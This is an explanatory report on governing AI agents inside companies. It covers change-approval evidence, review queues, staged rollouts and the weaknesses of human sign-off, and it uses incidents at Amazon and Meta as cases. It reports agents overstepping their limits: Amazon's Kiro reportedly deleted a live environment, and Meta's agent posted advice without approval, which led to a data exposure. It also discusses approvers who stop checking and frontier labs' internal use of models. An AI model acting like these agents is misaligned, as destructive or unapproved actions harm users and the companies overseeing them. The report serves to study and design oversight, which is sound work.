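In many IT departments, a change to software needs approval from a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote it. DORA, a software delivery research program now owned by Google, published its early results in the book *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to a passage from the book quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered from failures more slowly. Outside approval had no correlation with the proportion of changes that failed.

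DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which draws on its 2019 report, likewise found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. It suggests that slow approval can backfire because teams save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which do more damage if something goes wrong. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while the team is still working on it, with automated tests to catch mistakes. It also found that teams do better when they clearly understand the approval process, and an organization can make that process clearer without abolishing its board.

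DORA's evidence comes from surveys in which people who build and run software describe their own teams. It can show that outside approval and slow delivery are correlated, but not that one causes the other. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after stability problems. If boards mostly exist where software already fails often, they could prevent many failures even though having a board isn't correlated with the failure rate. It is easier to believe that boards slow delivery, since waiting for a meeting takes time whatever the board decides.

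DORA's surveys counted a change as failed when it caused trouble in production and the team had to fix or reverse it, but an agent review has a different purpose. A refund agent that pays the wrong customers without crashing could count as a successful change for months. Engineers can review each other's code well because they understand code, but they may know nothing about refund fraud. The 2019 results also predate agents built on language models.

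Records of boards' decisions add to the doubts about them. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million software changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. Those boards may have been approving everything they received, or teams may have known what the board would refuse and fixed their proposals first.

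A company can test whether its reviewers are reading the files by giving them one with a deliberate flaw, such as a refund tool with no spending limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests this kind of test for people who approve agents' actions, and it would work for reviewers of agents as well.

DORA's guidance still relies on the 2019 findings. More recently, Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing programs, studied approvals at financial services companies and reported "counterintuitive patterns" in how they affect delivery throughput. The study also measured delivery, so it cannot settle whether approval prevents harm.

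The findings are much stronger evidence against sending every agent to a board than against reviewing the refund agent closely. DORA recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny, and it lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake. It also keeps a role for the board in decisions that trade speed against business risk. At the retailer, the chief operating officer would settle that kind of dispute.

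### How long the queue takes

Slow reviews give builders a reason to skip them, so the retailer needs to know how long its own will take. Suppose one security reviewer handles every agent. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time from request to decision is

*1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

where capacity is the number of reviews the reviewer could complete in a month and arrivals is the number of new requests. With a capacity of 22 and 20 requests, the answer is half a month, or 15 days.

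| | Capacity per month | Requests per month | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 22 | 20 | 15 days |
| Slightly more requests | 22 | 21.5 | 60 days |
| Slightly more capacity | 24 | 20 | 7.5 days |
| Automated checks handle 14 requests | 22 | 6 | 1.9 days |

The review itself takes only about 1.4 days on average, and the rest of the 15 days is waiting. A reviewer with 22 slots and 20 requests a month has little slack to clear a backlog, so 7.5% more requests would raise the average from two weeks to two months, even though slots would still outnumber requests. An executive's appeal to build more agents could cause such an increase. With the original 20 requests, two more slots a month would halve the average time.

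The averages also hide some long waits. In the normal month, one request in 20 takes more than 45 days.

In the model, requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, and one reviewer takes them in order. Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and nobody gives up waiting. If every review took the same time, the mean in the normal month would fall from 15 days to about 8, which is a good reason to standardize the review file. A board that meets once a month would add an average wait of 15 days for the next meeting. The formula doesn't apply if requests exceed capacity, because the backlog keeps growing.

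The 1.9-day figure also depends on the six remaining requests being no harder than average, which is optimistic because automated checks would remove the easy ones. If the 14 easy reviews used to take half a day each, the six hard ones must take about 3.4 days each to give the same overall average, and the reviewer can complete only about nine of them a month. The mean time for a hard case would then be about 10 days. A second reviewer would reduce it to just under four days.

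Automated checks are still the best use of the retailer's effort, because they could give the builders of the 14 simple agents an answer within minutes. A program can confirm that an agent has an owner, uses an approved model and can read only the folder named in its file. It should check the agent's actual permissions, since a builder may describe them wrongly, and send any mismatch to a person. The reviewer should also examine a few automatic approvals each month to see whether the checks are missing anything.

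*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for people who oversee agents, and adding people or pausing low-priority work when requests exceed it. The same limit makes sense for reviewers of new agents. Without one, a reviewer facing 21.5 requests a month could keep the queue short by reading less of each file. The retailer would not see this in its waiting times, so it should also track how many of the planted flaws its reviewers catch.

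## Releasing an agent in stages and reviewing it again

The retailer's reviewers can only predict how the refund agent will behave with real customers, however carefully they read the file. A staged rollout lets them test that prediction while mistakes can still do little harm. The agent gains data, powers or users in steps, and it has to meet a condition before each one.

### The stages, from invented tickets to wider use

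| Stage | Condition for moving on | What the retailer logs | Who can move the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tickets only | The agent passes tests its builder has not seen, and the reviewers approve access to real tickets | Every test and step, with the agent's version | The builder or any reviewer can stop the tests |
| Real tickets, read-only | On several hundred tickets, the agent's refunds match what staff paid, or someone has explained the difference | What the agent read, what it would have paid and what staff did | The privacy or security reviewer |
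| Refunds proposed for approval | Supervisors rarely need to correct a proposal, and they catch errors planted to test them | What the supervisor saw, the decision and any correction | Any supervisor |
| Reversible refunds without approval | Staff seldom have to cancel a refund, and have shown that they can | Each refund and cancellation, and the time between them | Support or payments staff, or an automatic limit |
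| Wider powers and users | A separate decision for each new power or group | The same records, broken down by power and group | The same people, or an automatic limit |

The prior review has to finish before the read-only stage begins, because that stage already counts as real use. The risk of read-only access is easy to underrate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. The refund agent cannot lose money at this stage, but customers' details still reach the model's supplier.

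Engineers often call the read-only stage "shadow mode", a term unrelated to shadow agents. The agent works on the same tickets as the staff and changes nothing. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a rollout, partly because it exposes corrections that employees have been making without telling anyone. If support staff routinely fix wrong prices in the order system before paying a refund, an agent that uses the system's prices as they are will refund the wrong amount.

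A refund is hard to reverse once the money has left, so the retailer needs a way to cancel it before then. It could hold each refund for 24 hours and have staff check a sample every day, cancelling any mistakes they find. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid. That is sensible advice for large payments, but a trial is justified for held refunds of up to $50, with a daily limit on the total, because the possible loss is small.

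Anyone who handles an agent's work should be able to return the agent to an earlier stage at once, but each advance should need the reviewers' agreement. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or the coverage of the monitoring data changes, and keeping it there until new tests justify another attempt. Reviewers also need the early records to judge the later stages, so *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises keeping logs for at least the length of the rollout.

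### Rollouts at T-Tech, Google, Microsoft and Zup

The technology company T-Tech released a customer-support agent in similar steps. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company first recorded its human operators at work, typically for a week or at least one business cycle, and trained a model on the records. The model then proposed actions. It could navigate the software by itself, but an operator had to accept or correct anything consequential, such as a message to a customer.

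T-Tech used those decisions to train a second model, which scores each consequential action. Actions that reach a passing score go ahead, and the rest go to an operator. T-Tech sets the passing score so that operators would accept a target share of the actions that pass, for example 90%. At first a person still checked the last step of every session, but later the agent could complete some sessions alone. If results worsen for one type of request, the system stops acting alone on that type and goes back to proposing actions.

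In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, the agent completed 45% of sessions on its own and cut operators' active time per customer by 39%. Operators who graded the results blind found no significant difference in quality. However, the feedback was less clear than the plan assumed. Of the proposals operators rejected, 37.2% were matters of personal preference or optional steps, so a rejection often did not mean an error. A 90% target would also be too loose for the retailer, because with 1,500 refunds a month, it would let through up to 150 that a supervisor would have rejected.

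Google's reliability engineers built an agent called AI Operator that investigates alerts and fixes faults. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets out five levels of autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent manages a whole incident. Agents that change live systems begin at L2, where a person approves each fix. To reach L3, where it can act alone in well-defined cases, an agent must sustain a statistically significant success rate, measured against fixes that experts have verified. Google does not publish the rate it requires.

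Google stores a record of every AI Operator run. A separate control system checks each proposed fix, and if the risk looks high, it reduces an L3 request to L2 and refers it to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agents' actions or withdraw L3 permission everywhere. An agent can have different levels for different tasks. AI Operator fixes minor incidents alone but needs approval for critical operations, much as the refund agent would issue small refunds alone but need approval for large ones.

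Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance* describes how the company expanded its Employee Self-Service Agent in stages. The agent started with human resources, then added IT support and later campus services, and Microsoft released it to larger and larger groups of employees over several months. The project's leaders meet monthly to compare results with their targets, one of which is for the agent to resolve 40% of requests without a support ticket. Microsoft was still working toward that target after it had released the agent to the whole company, so meeting it was not a condition for expansion.

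Microsoft first piloted the agent in large, mainly English-speaking regions that together had more than half of its workforce. When it moved on to 21 countries in northern Europe, it learned from early deployments in the smaller markets that it needed to adapt the agent to each country's policies and circumstances.

*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* reports that the company's developers start by approving every file edit and command, and choose to switch the agent to autonomous mode as they gain confidence. This helped the agent spread, but confidence is a weak basis for giving it more freedom, since a developer can gain it from a run of easy tasks. Changes to the agent itself go through a stricter process, with automated checks between development, staging (a copy of the live environment) and production.

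### What a pilot can prove

The limit on what 300 clean tests can show applies equally to a pilot on real work. Suppose an agent fails seriously in a fraction *p* of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that it gets through 300 tasks without a serious failure is

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

If the agent's serious failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no serious failures in 300 tickets is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Such an agent would pass about one pilot in 20, so passing the pilot sets an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the retailer later extends the refund agent to all its brands and it handles 10,000 tickets a month, a 1% rate means about 100 serious failures a month.

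| Tasks without a serious failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in 10,000 tasks a month | Length of a pilot with 300 tasks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | Over 3 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | Over 8 years |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But no pilot of reasonable length can rule out very rare failures. For those, the retailer has to rely on restrictions that hold whatever the agent does, such as the $50 cap on each refund, which would limit the loss from a hundred wrong refunds to $5,000.

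A single serious failure in the 300 tasks raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, or 160 failures a month. Fixing the cause and starting the count again is reasonable if the fix works, but if it doesn't, the agent will eventually pass by luck if the team keeps repeating the pilot. An agent whose failure rate stays at 1% has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten pilots. Reviewers should therefore see every attempt, and they should define a serious failure before the pilot starts. For the refund agent, the definition could cover paying the wrong person, exceeding a limit and revealing another customer's details.

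In the proposal stage, a wrong refund that a supervisor stops still counts as a failure of the agent. Otherwise the pilot measures the agent and supervisor together, and its result no longer applies once the supervisor is less involved. Supervisors will also miss some errors, so someone else should check a sample of the agent's proposals without seeing the supervisors' decisions, as T-Tech's graders did.

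Like the tests, the pilot has to resemble the tasks the agent will handle later. Microsoft's pilot reached more than half the company but did not represent the smaller European markets. For the retailer, 300 tickets from February may include very few of the disputes over late presents that arrive in January.

### Why pilots become permanent

A pilot may have an end date in a project plan, but the agent's login usually keeps working afterward, so the agent can continue without anyone deciding that it should. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful. Organizations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he said, "but that day rarely comes".

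An agent can also drift into wider use through small changes. Two colleagues might ask to use the refund agent, then someone might turn off approval for small refunds during a busy weekend, and a month later the whole team might depend on it. Zup's coding agent began as a side project by two developers and gradually became a tool that others use every day. Box, a content-management company, instead treats "pilot" and "rollout" as distinct phases, and its *Rollout and scaled adoption* describes deciding to move an agent from one to the other.

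An expiry date on the agent's credentials forces such a decision, because without one the agent keeps running if nobody acts. The retailer could issue the pilot's login for 60 days. At 300 tickets a month, the reviewers could collect 300 results in the first month and examine them in the second while the pilot continues. They could then approve the next stage, extend the pilot once for a stated reason, or end it. If they do nothing, the login stops working and staff handle the tickets.

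An expiring login ends a pilot only if the builder cannot renew it and the system does not renew it automatically. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on the identities of software and AI agents, recommends issuing a credential for each task and warns that older release systems often need long-lived ones. Per-task credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, but the pilot can continue forever if a server issues a new credential for every ticket. The agent's permission to request credentials therefore has to expire too.

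An expiring login will lead managers to review the agent properly only if the retailer can manage without it. If the retailer reassigned its support staff during the pilot, letting the login lapse would leave customers waiting, so managers would renew it without looking at the results. Microsoft plans to stop employees from emailing its human resources department for help, so that they go to the agent first, but they will still be able to reach a person through the agent.

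### Changes that reopen approval

Approval covers the agent that the reviewers examined. Five kinds of change should bring it back to them:

- *A new model version.* The same instructions may lead to different refunds. The agent should repeat the tests and spend time in read-only mode before it pays anyone again. Where the supplier allows it, the retailer should fix the model version so that it cannot change unannounced.
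- *A new tool.* Zup's developers found that blocking the agent from deleting files achieved little while it could still delete them through the command line. Reviewers therefore have to consider the tools together. A tool that issues store credit, for example, could get around the refund limit.
- *A new data source.* Salesforce gave an internal agent a library of more than 1,000 articles, many of them outdated or overlapping. Employees had known what to ignore, but the agent took everything literally and sometimes answered incorrectly. A new source may also contain private data or text written by strangers.
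- *A new user group.* Other users ask different questions and work under different rules, as Microsoft found in northern Europe.
- *The power to start other agents.* One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what such sub-agents are doing. They should share their parent's limits as well as its permissions. If the refund agent started ten agents, each with its own $1,500 daily limit, they could pay out $15,000 a day.

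A supplier can also change how much human approval an agent's actions need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions of its coding agent on several plans would by default send actions to an automated check instead of asking the user. Administrators can fix the setting in advance, and on the enterprise plan the change was optional at first. Without these safeguards, a company that had approved the agent on the understanding that a person would confirm each command would have moved to a later stage of the rollout without deciding to.

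Most of these changes need only a partial review. If the head of support wants to add a second brand, the security reviewer doesn't need to check the same credentials again, but someone should test the agent on that brand's complaints. Automated tests are enough for corrections to the wording of the instructions, unless they change who gets a refund or how much. Sending every edit to the reviewers would fill their queue and encourage builders to stop reporting changes.

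### Whether sign-off at run time can replace prior review

The advantage of run-time sign-off over any earlier review is that the approver sees the actual case. A supervisor shown a $45 refund for a $12 order can stop it, even if no reviewer anticipated that mistake. This can tempt organizations to skip the earlier review and have a person approve every action.

However, people who approve many requests often stop checking them. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee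 would, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. Even so, the decline is a warning for the retailer, whose agent pays about 50 refunds a day, enough for one supervisor to reach 50 requests daily.

People pay more attention when they make fewer decisions, or larger ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some may do so because they prefer another approach. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time.

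Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. A retailer that answers every hard question in a review with "a supervisor will decide" can expect a similar result.

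*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not show what the action would do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 20.6% of practitioners said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

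*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching an agent and stepping in when needed may therefore suit them better than confirming every step. This approach works less well for an agent that pays refunds overnight, when people are less likely to be watching.

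*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests countering habit by rotating people between tasks as well as planting errors. Organizations can also have an automated check make the routine decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, such a check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, which would have raised the combined figure to 89.6%. Since some still get through, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this for production infrastructure, and one at the self-driving company Nuro who checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

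Even an attentive approver may lack the information needed to judge an action, because it may not be visible in the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, ten supervisors can each find a $45 refund reasonable without knowing that all ten refunds go to the same person.

Sign-off also comes too late to protect the customer's data, because the model's supplier already has it by then. Nor can a supervisor tell from a single refund whether the company should automate refunds at all. The prior review has to settle both questions, and it should also decide which refunds a supervisor should check.

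## Amazon and Meta: controls added after incidents

Amazon and Meta have both had serious incidents involving AI tools they built for their own engineers. The companies appear to have approved employees' use of the tools, but other checks were missing. Much of the detail comes from unnamed employees and leaked documents, and Amazon disputes some of it.

### Amazon's Kiro memo

In November 2025, two Amazon senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told engineers in a memo that Kiro, the company's own AI coding agent, was now its "recommended AI-native development tool". According to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025), Amazon would keep supporting the tools its engineers already used but did not plan to support any more from other companies. Reuters took this to exclude OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, among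 others. A month earlier, Amazon had marked Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment of about six months.

Some later accounts describe the memo as stricter. Docker, which sells isolated environments for running agents, writes that the memo set a target of 80% weekly use of Kiro and required a vice president's approval for outside tools. Reuters, which saw the memo, reported neither. An 80% target for AI coding in general has better support. According to the technology news site Futurism, employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, with no mention of Kiro. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* cites a Business Insider report that teams needed formal approval to use outside coding tools on production code or live products, but it does not specify a vice president.

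Even the milder version made Kiro the easier choice, because engineers had to ask before using Claude Code for production work. But this rule covered only the choice of tool, the broadest of the four meanings of approval, and not what Kiro could do while running with an engineer's access rights.

Amazon also ranked employees on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one after managers complained about the employee's low AI use. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that the company also gave in to employees who kept asking for Codex and Claude.

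### The December outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The outage affected one region in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live setup the service ran on.

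The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which a change like this would normally require.

Amazon responded in February that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role (a named set of permissions) had the wrong settings, and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It called the interruption brief, without giving its length, and said no customers had asked about it. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

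The Financial Times described a second outage, involving another Amazon coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told the technology news site GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, although Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro inherited those permissions, both the faulty role and the agent's decision contributed to the outage. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and an engineer with the same role might never have considered deleting a live service. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders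 can't check that without knowing how many changes people and agents each made.

It is also unclear whether someone approved the deletion or had allowed Kiro to proceed without asking. Amazon says Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action and lets users configure which actions it can take. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro did not have to ask. Docker also writes that no confirmation prompt appeared, and gives the wording of the engineer's request to Kiro, but it cites no source for either.

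Docker says the adoption target created the conditions for the outage. The timing fits, since the memo came out about three weeks earlier, but none of the reporting shows that the engineer used Kiro because of a target.

After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for "production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to a live system, or that a colleague must check each change the engineer makes there. Reviewing access would have helped only if the colleague had noticed that the role was too broad, whereas reviewing changes would have required another person to check the deletion itself. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

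### The March retail outages

Amazon's shopping website had a separate run of failures in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, on March 5, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account details for six hours.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV relays Business Insider's findings from internal Amazon documents on two of the outages. On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval. NDTV does not connect this much larger outage with AI. Docker attributes both outages to AI-written code, which Amazon denies.

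Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's stores, used part of a weekly meeting on March 10 to discuss the failures. A document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. According to Fortune (2026), Treadwell reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes.

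Amazon rejected much of this the next day. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Roytburg quotes the statement as attributing the advice to "an agent", but the text on Amazon's site has "an AI tool", so it is uncertain whether this incident involved an agent.

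Amazon's denial that it has a new rule for engineers who use AI conflicts with the reported sign-off rule, unless that was a proposal it never adopted. The denial is compatible with another reported measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, because the reset's requirements apply whether or not AI helped with a change. NDTV reports that engineers must have two people review their work, record the change in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules.

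The broader rule also suits the cause that Amazon gave. An engineer who follows bad AI advice but makes the change by hand may not consider it AI-assisted, in which case the senior sign-off rule wouldn't be applied. The broader rule would still apply because it covers every change to an important system.

Either rule takes up experienced engineers' time. Suppose one senior engineer signs off for six juniors, who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 15 minutes per change, the reviews take 15 hours a week. The engineer will be tempted to skim, especially if colleagues already do. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In it, 96% did not trust AI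 code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's shared record). Limiting the extra reviews to the 335 systems should leave reviewers more time for each change.

### The Meta incident

Meta's incident, also in March 2026, began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. The Information, which first reported the incident, writes that a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze the question. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on its user's behalf. Meta's agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

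The advice was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. As a result, engineers without authorization could reach sensitive company and user data for almost two hours, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made the data public.

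Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton put the responsibility on the engineer who followed the agent's advice. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Clayton said that a disclaimer in the post's footer identified the author as a bot, and that the engineer's own reply showed they knew this. Clayton also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer had known better or made other checks.

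Clayton's account is probably right about how the data became exposed, but posting is itself an action. If an agent shows its user a draft, the user can correct or discard it before everyone who reads the forum can see it. The account also doesn't explain why one employee could expose so much data by following a single piece of advice. An employee told The Information that other security issues made the incident worse, according to Privacy Guides.

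Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety vendor RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" because a person's trust was enough. Limiting an agent's permissions, the main safeguard against an accident like Amazon's in December, would not have been enough here because the employee already had the access needed to cause the exposure.

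ITPro reports that the incident prompted a security review. In a statement, Clayton described what the employee should have done but did not mention any new restriction on the agent. Amazon blamed user error in December but still introduced peer review.

### What prior review could have caught

| Incident | Approval that existed | What was missing | Would prior review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
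| Amazon, December | Kiro as a tool, and the engineer's own access | Limits on Kiro's access, and a second person's approval | Probably, if reviewers tested Kiro's powers in production |
| Amazon, March 2 | Apparently the AI tool | A check on the advice before the engineer used it | Possibly, if reviewers examined the tool's sources |
| Amazon, March 5 | A formal process for production changes | Enforcement of that process | Reviewing an agent would not have helped, as far as the reports show |
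| Meta, March | Apparently the in-house agent | The engineer's approval of the post, and a check on the change that exposed data | The unapproved post, probably; the exposure, probably not |

The December outage is the best argument for prior review. If reviewers had asked what the worst thing an agent could do with an engineer's permissions was, deleting a live service would probably have been one of their first answers, even if they had not predicted that Kiro would delete Cost Explorer. The senior AWS employee who spoke to the Financial Times called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

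But the review would have had to cover using Kiro to run commands on a live service, not just to write code. In its statement on the outage, Amazon does not mention any earlier review of that use.

Because the engineer's role was broader than Amazon expected, reviewers would also have had to test its permissions, for example by trying a deletion in a copy of the service. The result would apply only to that role, and Kiro could inherit a different one from the next engineer. A more practical control would be to give Kiro its own identity that cannot delete live environments, no matter who starts Kiro. An engineer who needs to delete one could do so personally, with a colleague's approval.

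Before the March 2 outage, reviewers could have asked which documents the AI tool used. No reviewer can check every page of a large company's wiki, but they could have required the tool to show the date of each page it based its advice on. The engineer might then have noticed that the tool was using an outdated page. But better advice would not have fixed the weakness Amazon identified, which was that its systems let one team's error affect more than it should have.

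The March 5 outage, by contrast, happened because someone did not use the approval process Amazon already had. A release pipeline that rejects any change without a recorded approval would have been harder to bypass, provided that engineers had no other way to deploy changes. Another review board would have been as easy to bypass as the existing process.

At Meta, a short test would probably have shown that the agent could post without asking, but reviewers might not have thought that serious. By the standards suggested earlier for the retailer, an agent that posts on an internal forum would be low or medium risk, because only staff see the post and someone can delete it within minutes. The harm came from what a reader did after seeing the post, which is hard to include in a risk score for the agent.

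Requiring the engineer to approve the post might not have prevented the exposure either, because the engineer had asked an agent to analyze the question and may not have known the answer. It would be more reliable to require a second approval for any change that gives more employees access to user data. That check would work whether the bad advice came from an agent, a colleague or an old wiki page.

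All these judgments benefit from hindsight. Testing for deletion is an obvious idea now that Kiro has reportedly deleted an environment, but a reviewer in November 2025 might have worried more about insecure code.

### What the cases imply for shadow agents

None of the reports describes an employee hiding an agent from the company. Amazon had recommended Kiro to its engineers, and Meta's engineer used an in-house tool whose posts carried a disclaimer. The closest case to bypassing approval was the March 5 production change. It is good evidence that skipping a review can be expensive, but not that an agent was involved.

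The incidents therefore cannot show whether shadow agents are more dangerous than approved ones. That comparison would require the number of incidents and agents in each group, and press reports give neither. Approved agents may also be easier to identify after something goes wrong. Meta's investigators had a labeled post to examine. If an employee had copied the same advice from an unregistered agent and posted it under their own name, the company might have recorded the incident as a human mistake.

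A shadow agent, such as an unapproved script, can inherit an engineer's permissions, as Kiro reportedly did in the December outage. Registering the script would not make it safer unless someone also reduced its permissions.

Some of the controls Amazon added could stop such a script even if nobody knew about it. For example, if a live system accepts a change only after two people have reviewed it, an unregistered agent cannot make that change alone. But the review requirement would not stop the agent from sending customers' data to an outside model, because sending data does not change the live system.

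## How frontier AI developers review models before using them internally

Amazon and Meta had to reconsider their controls after something went wrong. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to decide on approval earlier because their own staff are the first to use each new model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it.

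A new model can gain a lot of power without anyone granting a new permission, because employees already run coding agents that have logins, tools and access to the company's code, and the developer only has to connect those agents to the new model. A new model can change most of a frontier developer's in-house agents on the same day, whereas at the retailer, reviewers would only have to check one refund agent again.

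### Why internal use comes first

Developers spend weeks or months using, testing and improving their most advanced models before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, although OpenAI may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, and Anthropic then gave access only to selected partners.

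Developers also want to use the model for their own work. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Delaney and colleagues expect some developers to hold back models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. The most capable models might then never get the outside testing that comes with a public launch.

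Staff may also have access to a riskier version of a model than customers do. For research, developers often use "helpful-only" models, which they design to comply with any request. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite a model's instructions. An internal agent may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or use other AI systems.

A rule that takes effect when a model goes on sale misses all of this, much as a purchase review misses an agent that nobody buys. Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the rules that governments adopted or proposed in 2025:

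- *Scope.* It may be unclear whether internal use counts at all, or where exempt research ends and everyday use begins. Under a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, regulators could enforce the rules only once a developer released a system externally.
- *Timing.* Lawmakers had products with separate versions in mind. A developer can retrain an internal model and connect it to other systems continuously, with no obvious moment for a new assessment.
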